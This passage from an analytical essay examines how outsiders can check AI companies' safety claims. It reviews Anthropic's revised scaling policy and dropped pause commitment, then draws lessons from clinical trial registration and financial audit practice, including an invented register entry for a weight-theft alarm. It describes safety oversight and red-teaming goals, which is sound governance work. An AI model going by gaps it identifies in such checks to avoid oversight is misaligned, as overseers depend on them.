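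The reason for ending the data review is plausible but hard to evaluate. A review that finds nothing new may be redundant, or it may be too weak to find existing problems. Anthropic could tell these apart by planting conflicting examples in the data and checking whether the review caught them. Anthropic reported that a later repeat of the review also flagged nothing, but that is consistent with both explanations.

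Anthropic had already changed another part of the goal in July. The original goal was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the updated version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can postpone the deadline. If Anthropic revised the document on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. There is a case for the change, because a draft that has not shaped any deployed model matters less to the public. Anthropic put the old and new wording side by side in the log, so any reader can work out the effect on the deadline.

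The goal also remains in another part of the roadmap, where in October Anthropic still listed consistent alignment audits and "other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the work it expected to have mostly finished by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research. That time may be close. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on current ones.

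Of the six pieces of work on the October list, Anthropic had reported three as achieved (the security research, the red-teaming and the policy proposals) and retired one. The other two, automated investigation of attacks and close monitoring of its own AI development, were due on 1 January 2027. So it had finished half of the list rather than most of it, although the models behind the November decision may still be some time away.

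A deadline tied to an event also depends on how the company defines the event. In April Anthropic specified that the doubling referred to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity. This probably makes the threshold harder to reach, since progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a further update to the same threshold. A checker therefore needs to save the definition along with the goal.

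Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. The next report after August is due by February 2027 and will show whether Anthropic counts the constitution goal as missed.

### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic made a much larger change when it introduced the roadmap. Until February 2026, it had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the two policies for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund find that the new version also moved some of the strictest requirements into a list of industry-wide recommendations. One was security strong enough to stop governments from stealing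 model weights.

Anthropic (2026) revised its policy openly. It announced the new version on the day it took effect and did not claim to have met the old standard. In the new version, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would be overstating completion if it now said it had put in place everything it promised in 2023 and cited the 2026 policy as evidence.

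An open revision can still be hard to follow. Anthropic's policy page links to a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for each version from 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 3.0. So much of version 3.0 was new that a redline might not have helped. A table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been more useful, and Williams and Freund supply much of that information.

They also point out that the old commitment was never absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development either if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models or if all its relevant competitors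 have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise for the most likely situation, a close race against competitors with weaker safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or to reach a level of security that he thought unachievable in time. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews as the penalty for missing them.

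A decision on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, shows why this pressure mattered. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks. To its credit, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report anyway. Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

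Karnofsky's argument applies to completion claims generally. The more a company loses by admitting that a safeguard isn't ready, the more reason it has to conclude that the safeguard is ready. Anthropic's admission about the constitution goal fits his view, since the company disclosed a shortfall when it faced only some embarrassment for doing so. One example is weak evidence, though, and a small penalty also gives a company less reason to finish the work.

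Critics reply that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its commitments, but argues that it still broke them and should bear the consequences. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that the company benefited from a promise it should never have made.

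In a second post, Mowshowitz objects to the new policy itself. It sets no fixed condition that a model must meet before release, and in most cases Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough. He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that the model is safe. If he is right, the pressure to release a model now affects the safety arguments instead of the thresholds.

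Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more positively. They think an honest policy is better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow, and they value the roadmap and Risk Reports. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest the company could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap, which would have bound it without requiring a pause.

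According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, nine months after the rewrite, to work on protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer. The delay was Anthropic's own choice and does not restore the old commitment, since the company had specified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he favours slowing down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

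News reports differed on what Anthropic was delaying. Lotz (2026) refers to a training delay in the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. If Anthropic later says it kept to the delay, a checker will need its original statement to know what the delay covered.

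### How to compare two versions of a goal

The comparison takes three steps, and the first has to happen before anyone knows whether the goal will change.

1. **Save the original.** Keep a dated copy of the company's own words, preferably in a public web archive that it does not control. Include linked documents, definitions and any details hidden until a reader clicks on them. Anthropic's summary of its data retention goal promised more than the details did, while its summary of the security improvements read the same in May and October although it had added new goals to the list. If parts of the document are redacted, note where, because the company could change those parts without outsiders noticing.

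2. **List the changes.** Put the first wording, every later wording and the final report side by side. Look for each of the six kinds of change, and record when the company made it, what reason it gave and whether it appears in the change log. Compare the final report with the goal even if the goal never changed, since Anthropic's red-teaming test became narrower without any edit to the text.

3. **Judge the result against both texts.** Give one verdict for the goal as first announced and another for the goal as it stood when the company reported success. Mark anything that rests only on the company's word as unverified. For Anthropic's simulation of extreme security, the record could read: "May 2026 wording: Phase 1 reported complete, not independently confirmed. February 2026 wording: partly complete, because the company says it did not focus on physical security."

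## What clinical trial registration shows about checking reports

Outsiders can save a goal's original wording only if they know the goal exists, and few people think to save it in time. In medicine, researchers enter a clinical trial's plan and main outcomes in a public online register before the trial starts, a practice called prospective registration. The register dates the entry and keeps every later version, so anyone can compare the published results with the plan. Anthropic's change log does something similar for its safety goals, but Anthropic runs the log itself.

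### Why medical journals demanded registration

Suppose a company tests a painkiller on 400 people and plans to measure their pain after 12 weeks. The drug makes no difference to pain, but the people who took it slept slightly better in week 4. The company could leave the trial unpublished, or it could publish a paper about sleep and never mention that the trial was about pain. The second option is called outcome switching, and the company could do it even if every number in the paper were correct.

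Outcome switching works because trials measure many things. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing, a trial with one outcome has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 14 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Outcomes in a real trial are usually related, as pain and sleep are, so the true figure would be lower than 51% but still well above 5%. Someone who picks the main outcome after seeing the results will therefore often find a positive result to report.

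Medical journal editors also worried about trials that were never published. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors wrote in *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004) that researchers and editors both prefer clear positive results, and that results that threaten someone's financial interests are especially likely to stay hidden. Doctors rely on evidence from many trials, so hiding the failures makes a treatment look better than it is. The committee's 11 member journals, which included The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that they would consider a trial only if researchers had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

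### How the register works

The editors accepted only registers that were free to search, open to everyone and run by a non-profit body, and that had a way to check that entries were valid. The only one they knew of that qualified was ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs.

In *Update on Trials Registration*, the editors De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (May 2005) adopted the World Health Organization's list of 20 items that a trial registration must include. One is the primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Researchers should state when they will measure it, as in "blood pressure at 12 months", so that they can't choose the most flattering month later. The editors also complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. They said they would treat a registration with uninformative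 entries as inadequate, just like one with blank fields.

A US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), added a deadline for results. A trial's sponsor, the organisation in charge of it, must post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date. That is the day researchers examine the last participant for the primary outcome. The law covers only certain trials of drugs and medical devices, and some sponsors can delay for up to two more years, for instance while they seek approval for a new product. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule took effect in January 2017.

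Each entry also has a status, such as "recruiting" or "completed", which the sponsor is supposed to keep current. If a trial listed as recruiting or active has passed its completion date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years, the register shows the status as "unknown". Data Lookout's *The One-Word Test for Abandoned Clinical Trials* (2026) compares two trials that were both years past their expected dates. Both sponsors had entered "recruiting", so the trials would look equally current without this expiry rule. Janssen had updated its entry that July, in the latest of 63 versions, but nobody had edited the other entry, for a breast cancer trial, since June 2014.

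A sponsor might also leave a finished trial marked as ongoing to avoid reporting its results. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites earlier research by Jones and colleagues that found sponsors doing this on purpose. The US law makes this tactic less useful because, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, the deadline runs from the anticipated completion date if the sponsor gives no actual one. The sponsor could push the anticipated date back, but it is legally responsible for the date's accuracy, and the old date stays in the entry's history.

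### How often papers depart from the registered plan

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which a paper should report every planned outcome and declare any change.

For each of the 67 trials, a researcher looked for the last plan dated before the trial began. This was the published protocol (the full written plan) if there was one, and otherwise an old version of the register entry. The researcher then searched the paper for every planned outcome, a second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

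The trials had 97 planned primary outcomes, and the papers reported 74 of them (76%) correctly. In 13 trials (19%), at least one primary outcome was missing. The papers reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying they were new.

In all, 58 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. That figure is less serious than it sounds, because a typical trial had a dozen secondary outcomes and omitting one was enough to count. Goldacre and colleagues also chose not to judge whether a discrepancy changed a trial's conclusions. The 19% figure is more troubling because it concerns the primary outcome, which is what the researchers designed the trial to measure.

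The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, asking them to publish a correction letter for each.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 20 | 16 |
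| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 58 | 23 |

The Annals and the BMJ published their letters online immediately, while The Lancet took 150 days on average. The percentages for the Annals and the BMJ mean little because they come from so few trials. NEJM had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter, so a journal's willingness to print corrections doesn't reliably show how accurate its papers are.

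NEJM's editors replied that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol and register entry. This was a reasonable point, since 19 of their 22 trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial. But few readers will spend hours checking one paper, and the editors themselves made a mistake when they tried. They defended a paper by citing a result from the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was for four weeks after treatment ended. JAMA's editors wrote that inaccuracies in a register were more a matter for the people who oversee it. Both journals also said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although their papers reported unplanned ones.

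COMPare accepted any change to a trial's plan that the paper declared. The Annals editors objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since a plan can turn out to be wrong. That would be a good argument against forbidding changes, which COMPare did not do. The team followed the same rule in its own study, where it added two outcomes that were not in its original plan and declared both.

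### Positive results before and after registration

Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

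Registration would explain this drop, because a researcher who has publicly named the primary outcome can't easily replace it with one that happened to go well. But Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Heart patients were receiving better standard care by the later period, which leaves a new drug less room to improve on it. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first.

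The dividing line is also imprecise, because ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, the journals' rule began in 2005, and a large trial published in 2001 would have started well before either. The drop is too big to be due to chance, but the study cannot show how much of it came from registration. The study also covers only large, publicly funded trials in one branch of medicine, and companies with a product to sell may behave differently.

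### Late results and rare penalties

The first results under the clarified US rule were due in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole register on 16 September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and 964 late, and had reported none for the other 1,523. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

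The deadline still seems to have had some effect. DeVito and colleagues found that reporting rose steeply as the due date approached, especially among companies. After adjusting for other differences between trials, they calculated that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a university or other non-government sponsor.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, said in 2026 that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results on the register. The equivalent share in 2019 was 36%, so reporting may have improved, but the two analyses selected their trials differently. On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results or had not finished the register's quality checks.

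Stronger action is rare. The FDA first sends a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and can fine a sponsor that does not fix the problem within 30 days. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. The March messages covered more than 12 times as many trials as all those pre-notices. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors* gives the maximum fine in 2026 as $15,107 a day. Over a year, that would come to about $5.5 million for one trial. A July 2026 copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* notices page lists the eight recipients, and its column for fines is empty.

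Enforcement has continued since then. The FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October over missing trial data (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Europe's medicines regulator has also started to enforce its disclosure rules, according to *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026).

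FDA officials see their record more favourably. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) write that the stepwise notices have been "very effective for those trials receiving notices". They also point out that fewer than 15% of the registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appear to fall under the law, so universities and companies would have to publish most results voluntarily. Both points are fair, but if the notices usually work, that is also a reason to send more of them.

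Outsiders have tried publicity instead. Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* publicly lists overdue trials with each sponsor's name and the number of days overdue. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) used its data to press 39 sponsors with many missing results. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*. Some of the sponsors got worse, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the campaign contributed to the small average gain. UAEM had also petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and impose fines. The FDA agreed to publish them but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

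### A register entry for a safety measure

A register of AI safety measures could copy most of this system. A company would enter a goal and the test for it before running the test. An outside organisation would date the entry and keep every version. If the company stopped confirming the status, the status would change to "unknown", and the register would list overdue results under the company's name. This invented entry shows how that might look for a security measure.

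| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | SM-0147, registered 12 January 2027 |
| Company and person responsible | Example AI, head of security |
| Measure | An alarm that blocks large unexplained transfers of model weights |
| Coverage | All three data centres and every model the company runs, including those only its staff use |
| Stage | Now: started. Goal: shown to be effective by 30 June 2027 |
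| Primary outcome | How many of 60 simulated thefts, 20 at each data centre, the alarm stops before 1% of the weights have left. Outside testers choose the methods and make the attempts between 1 April and 30 June 2027 |
| Result that counts as success | At least 19 of 20 at every data centre |
| Secondary outcomes | Hours the alarm was out of service, and false alarms per week |
| Status | In progress, last confirmed 12 January 2027. Changes to "unknown" after 90 days without confirmation |
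| Results due | 31 August 2027, whether or not the alarm succeeds |
| Kept private | The methods of attack and the locations of the data centres |
| Changes | 2 March 2027: third data centre removed because the company has sold it. Total attempts reduced to 40. Earlier version still available |

Suppose that in July the company announces, "Our alarm stopped 95% of simulated thefts." A checker who opened the entry would expect results for 40 attempts at two data centres. If the alarm had stopped 19 of 20 attempts at one data centre and the company had never tested the other, the 95% would be accurate but would cover only half of the registered attempts. Without the entry, a reader would have no reason to ask about the second data centre. The removal of the third data centre should not worry anyone, because the company declared it a month before the tests began and gave a reason that outsiders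 can check.

The entry expires after ninety days unless someone confirms it. That period is a guess at a reasonable compromise. The two years used on ClinicalTrials.gov would be too long, because an AI company may release several models in that time. If the period were very short, staff would have to confirm dozens of entries every week and would soon do it without looking. Even a careless confirmation is of some use to a checker, because it is a dated statement from a named person that the entry was still true.

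A deadline also makes missing results easier to interpret. Once the company has registered a date for publishing its results, a blank results field on 1 September means the company either is late or has dropped the promise. A tracker can report "Example AI, 1 day overdue" without any information about the alarm.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Such a register would work only if safety measures resemble trials in the ways that make registration useful. One important difference is that a trial's result is fixed after the last participant's last visit, so researchers can report it once. An alarm has to keep working while the company adds data centres and trains new models, so a good result in June may not hold in December. The company could register a separate test for each period or each major model, as in the invented entry for April to June. This would suit a promise to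 test a safeguard, but a promise to "prioritise safety research" would still have no result to register.

Medicine also has outcomes that people already agree on, such as death within five years. AI companies often have to invent their measures, and a test that was hard in January may be too easy by June. A strict ban on changes would force companies to keep using bad tests. COMPare's rule would work better because it allows any change that the company declares.

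A safety register would not stop a company from choosing an easy test. An ethics committee normally approves a clinical trial before it begins, and the 2005 list has a field for that approval. A safety register would need a similar review, or its users would have to judge for themselves whether stopping 19 thefts out of 20 is good enough.

A clinical trial is also much harder to run in secret than an AI test. A large trial involves hospitals, hundreds of patients and years of work. A company can often test a model in a day, so it could try a test privately and register it only after the model had passed. The entry would predate the official test and look proper. Even in medicine, many researchers don't register in time. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025), only 64% of 1,091 trials with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017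 had been registered prospectively. In the invented entry, outside testers choose the methods of attack after the company registers, which makes testing privately beforehand less useful.

Registration took hold partly because researchers need to publish in journals, and journal editors could refuse unregistered trials. AI companies publish on their own websites without needing an editor's permission. The groups that grade these companies could partly fill the editors' role by giving full credit only for results that a company had registered in advance. Losing credit would be a weaker threat than rejection by The Lancet, but these groups could adopt the rule without waiting for a law.

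Someone also has to check the reports against the entries. COMPare found undeclared changes in most of its trials even though the earlier plans were on record, and in many cases public before the paper appeared. Checking would be easier in AI because there would be few entries. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks each registered 20 measures, there would be 240 entries. At COMPare's pace of one to seven hours each, one person could compare them all with the companies' reports in 6 to 42 working weeks. This would catch switched tests and missing results, but not false results. For example, if the testers had counted 30 blocked thefts and the company reported 38, its report would still match the entry.

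Weak enforcement would probably be a problem for a safety register too, at least at first. A voluntary register could not fine anyone, and the American experience suggests that regulators may hesitate to do so even when they can. Under the American law, a sponsor commits a violation by failing to report a result, whether or not the drug worked, and that rule is worth copying whatever the penalty. A safety register could list a company as overdue if it published nothing, but not if it reported on time that its alarm had stopped only 12 of 40 thefts. The company would then have less to lose by admitting that a safeguard didn't work than by staying silent.

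## What accounting assurance shows about checking reports

A public register can reveal that a company switched its test, but to find out whether the company miscounted the results, someone has to see its records. Accountants have examined financial reports in this way for well over a century. In this service, called assurance, an independent practitioner states a conclusion on whether someone else's report is free of material error, meaning an error big enough to affect a reader's decisions.

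Suppose a company announces in January 2027, "In 2026 we completed a safety review before every model release." It made 400 releases that year, of which eight were major new models and the rest were updates. An auditor would start by working out everything the announcement claims.

### Breaking one statement into several

When managers publish accounts, they make several claims about each figure, often implicitly. Auditors call these claims assertions and test them separately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States, groups assertions into five categories in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. The table applies these categories to the safety reviews.

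| Assertion | In a company's accounts | In the claim about safety reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The recorded sales took place during the year | The recorded reviews took place, each before its release |
| Completeness | No debts are missing | No releases are missing from the list of 400 |
| Valuation or allocation | Unsold stock appears at the right amount | A review recorded as full was not a shortened one |
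| Rights and obligations | The company owns the building it lists | Hard to apply. The nearest question is whether the company controls the measure or depends on a supplier for it |
| Presentation and disclosure | A one-off gain does not appear as ordinary sales | Readers can tell whether "release" includes models that only staff use |

The first two assertions require searches in opposite directions. To test whether the reviews took place, an auditor starts from the safety team's list and looks for evidence of each one, such as test results and a dated approval. To test whether any reviews are missing, the auditor has to start from a record that the safety team does not keep, such as the log of every model version on the company's servers. An auditor who used only the safety team's list could confirm all 400 reviews on it and still miss a 401st release that was never reviewed.

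Auditors also check that events are recorded in the right period, because a company can improve this year's figures by recording next January's sales in December. The Center for Audit Quality (2014), an American audit industry group, recommends testing sales from just before and just after the end of the year and looking for evidence that the goods had been delivered. For a safety review, the equivalent cutoff is the release date. A review that ended two days after release may be genuine and thorough, but it doesn't support the company's claim to have finished it beforehand. Outsiders could not determine whether the review of Google's updated Deep Think was finished before release, but an auditor with the test logs could probably have done so in an afternoon.

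### Which evidence counts for more

Under the PCAOB standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is also generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, as are originals compared with copies. The company's own records are more reliable if it has good controls over who can change them.

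The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's financial controls, also ranks four ways of testing a control, listed below from weakest to strongest.

| Method | How an auditor might test the safety reviews | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the head of safety whether every release had one | The head of safety may be mistaken or lying |
| Observation | Sit in on a review | It is one review on one day, and people may take more care with an auditor in the room |
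| Inspection | Read the files from past reviews | Someone may have written them afterwards |
| Re-performance | Run the tests again on a saved copy of the model | The tests may have been the wrong ones |

Under either standard, an auditor can never conclude that a control works from inquiry alone, that is, just by asking people about it. Yet much of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from inquiry, including the replies to the Future of Life Institute's survey and the answers Google's spokesperson gave about Deep Think. The institute has to take the replies on trust because it has no right to inspect anything.

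Collecting more evidence of the same poor quality doesn't help much. A system card, a blog post and a spokesperson's email may all repeat what one safety manager told the communications team. Auditors also need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. One release without a review is enough to disprove a claim that every release is reviewed.

### How sure the auditor is

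Accountants also check reports that contain no financial figures. The main international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It defines two levels of assurance. Proposals for auditing AI companies also use assurance levels.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then gives an opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company completed a safety review before every release in 2026." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion as a double negative, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company released a model without a review."

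A practitioner might give the limited conclusion after interviewing staff and reading a few files. The standard still requires this work to raise readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". But a company could describe either result as "independently assured", so readers need to check the wording of the conclusion to tell which one it received.

The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, and a misstatement can be unintentional. A checker should treat overstated completion in much the same way. For Anthropic's red-teaming goal, an auditor would have to decide whether calling the goal complete without a test on chemical weapons was a material misstatement. Anthropic's disclosure of which classifiers it had tested would count in its favour.

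Sometimes the auditor can't get enough evidence for either level of assurance. If a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor must decline to give any conclusion or withdraw from the work. Auditors of financial controls must do the same if the company restricts what they can examine. Such a refusal is like a verdict of "unverified" on a completion claim.

A newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers sustainability reports, on subjects such as a company's emissions or working conditions. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), it takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Practitioners who are not accountants can also use it. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists preconditions, including that the company must have used suitable criteria to prepare its report and that the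 practitioner must expect to be able to get the evidence. Notes by New Zealand's standard-setter, XRB, on the final text add that practitioners do not give assurance on the outcome of forward-looking statements. Assurance on an AI company's safety roadmap would therefore not mean that the company will meet its goals.

### Controls that exist and controls that work

Auditors check whether a control would prevent the problem if people carried it out as written, which the PCAOB calls design effectiveness. They also check whether people do carry it out, which the PCAOB calls operating effectiveness.

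Companies that handle other firms' data often buy a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines their controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months.

Suppose an AI company requires two people to approve any access to its model weights. On 31 March an auditor reads the rule, tries to open the weights with one approval and fails. This test shows that the measure is in place and would support a Type 1 report. Another auditor examines the access records from January to June and finds that an engineer got in with one approval on three occasions, all in the week before a product launch. A manager had switched off the second approval to save time and switched it back on afterwards, so the test on 31 March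 could not have found the problem.

The three exceptions would not automatically make the control ineffective. Financial auditors accept that a control can be effective without working every time, because one unsigned invoice among thousands rarely does much damage. But a thief needs to copy model weights only once, so a safety auditor would have to set a much stricter limit on exceptions, and for some controls the limit should probably be zero.

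Judging a control's design is also harder in AI than in accounting. Accountants know from long experience how people steal money, so they can say with some confidence that requiring a second signature would prevent a particular kind of false payment. Nobody has comparable experience of stopping a well-resourced group from getting past a biological weapons filter. An auditor could confirm that the filter ran on every request for six months and still not know whether it would have stopped a skilled attacker.

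### How many releases to check

Reading the files for all 400 releases might take months, so an auditor might check a random sample. Suppose the auditor picks 59 releases at random and finds that every one had a review before it went out. If the company had in fact skipped the review for 5% of its releases, each pick would have had a 95% chance of landing on a reviewed one. The chance of 59 in a row would have been:

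0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The chance of a clean sample would therefore have been less than 1 in 20, and lower still if a larger share of reviews had been skipped. This is what auditors mean when they say, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. A sample of 58 would just miss that standard, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051.

Ruling out a lower failure rate takes a much larger sample:

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Random cases needed, all without a failure |
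|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers assume a very large number of releases, and somewhat smaller samples would be enough for 400 releases. If one of the 59 sampled releases had no review, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 8%, and would already know that the claim about "every" release was false.

Even the clean sample of 59 doesn't show that every release had a review. The company could have skipped reviews for nearly 20 of the 400 releases, possibly including its most capable model. The PCAOB recognises that auditors may need to examine every item when there are only a few large ones, or when software can do the checking. A sensible auditor would therefore read the files for all eight major models and take a random sample of the 392 updates. A script could compare review and release dates for all 400, which would catch late reviews but wouldn't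 show whether the reviews were done carefully.

The arithmetic also depends on how the auditor chose the sample. If the company picks the 59 files, they show nothing about the rest. An auditor may pick suspicious releases, such as any that went out on the same day as a competitor's, but can't project those results onto the others. A random sample covers only the list it came from. If a company's list of releases begins with the public launch, no sample from it will cover earlier use by the company's own staff, which at OpenAI began before external testing had finished.

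### Estimates of how much is finished

Companies need to report on projects that take years before those projects end. Builders of power stations and railways have long used the percentage-of-completion method, in which they record revenue in proportion to the work done. They often measure that work by dividing the cost so far by the expected total cost.

Suppose a builder will receive 120 million for a plant and has spent 60 million so far. It expects the plant to cost 100 million, so it reports the work as 60% complete and records 72 million of revenue. Now suppose the plant will really cost 150 million.

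| In millions | With the builder's estimate | With the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price | 120 | 120 |
| Spent so far | 60 | 60 |
| Total expected cost | 100 | 150 |
| Share complete | 60% | 40% |
| Revenue recorded so far | 72 | 48 |
| Revenue minus spending so far | 12 profit | 12 loss |

The low estimate has added 24 million to revenue, even though every invoice is genuine and the builder has reported its spending correctly. The builder's real position is worse than the last row shows, because it will spend 150 million to earn 120 million, and accounting rules generally require it to record the whole 30 million loss as soon as it expects the loss.

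An auditor can check the 60 million against invoices and bank payments. The 100 million is a forecast, so the auditor has to ask how the builder arrived at it, how accurate its earlier forecasts were, and whether the engineers on site agree with head office.

An AI company that says it has finished 60% of its security programme is making the same kind of estimate, but the total amount of work is even less certain. If Anthropic had reported its work on isolated networks as a percentage, the figure should have fallen when the company began to doubt that such networks would be feasible soon, even though nobody had undone any of the work. A builder also learns the true total when the plant opens, but work on protecting a model has no equivalent end point, so a bad estimate may never be discovered.

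Toshiba, the Japanese electronics and engineering group, shows how managers can exploit estimates. According to BTW Media, Japan's securities watchdog began asking about Toshiba's use of percentage-of-completion accounting on infrastructure projects, and in April 2015 the company set up a committee to investigate. Toshiba's own chairman led it. Governance for Stakeholders (2021) recounts that in May the inquiry widened to other projects and passed to an independent committee, whose members included a former senior Tokyo prosecutor.

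The independent committee reported in July that Toshiba had overstated its operating profit by 151.8 billion yen, or about $1.2 billion, since 2008. This was roughly three times Toshiba's first estimate, according to *Toshiba inflated profits by $1.2bn for many years*, a Reuters story in Gulf Times. Only part of the total came from long-term projects. The committee also examined expenses in the visual products business, the value of semiconductor stock and sales of computer parts.

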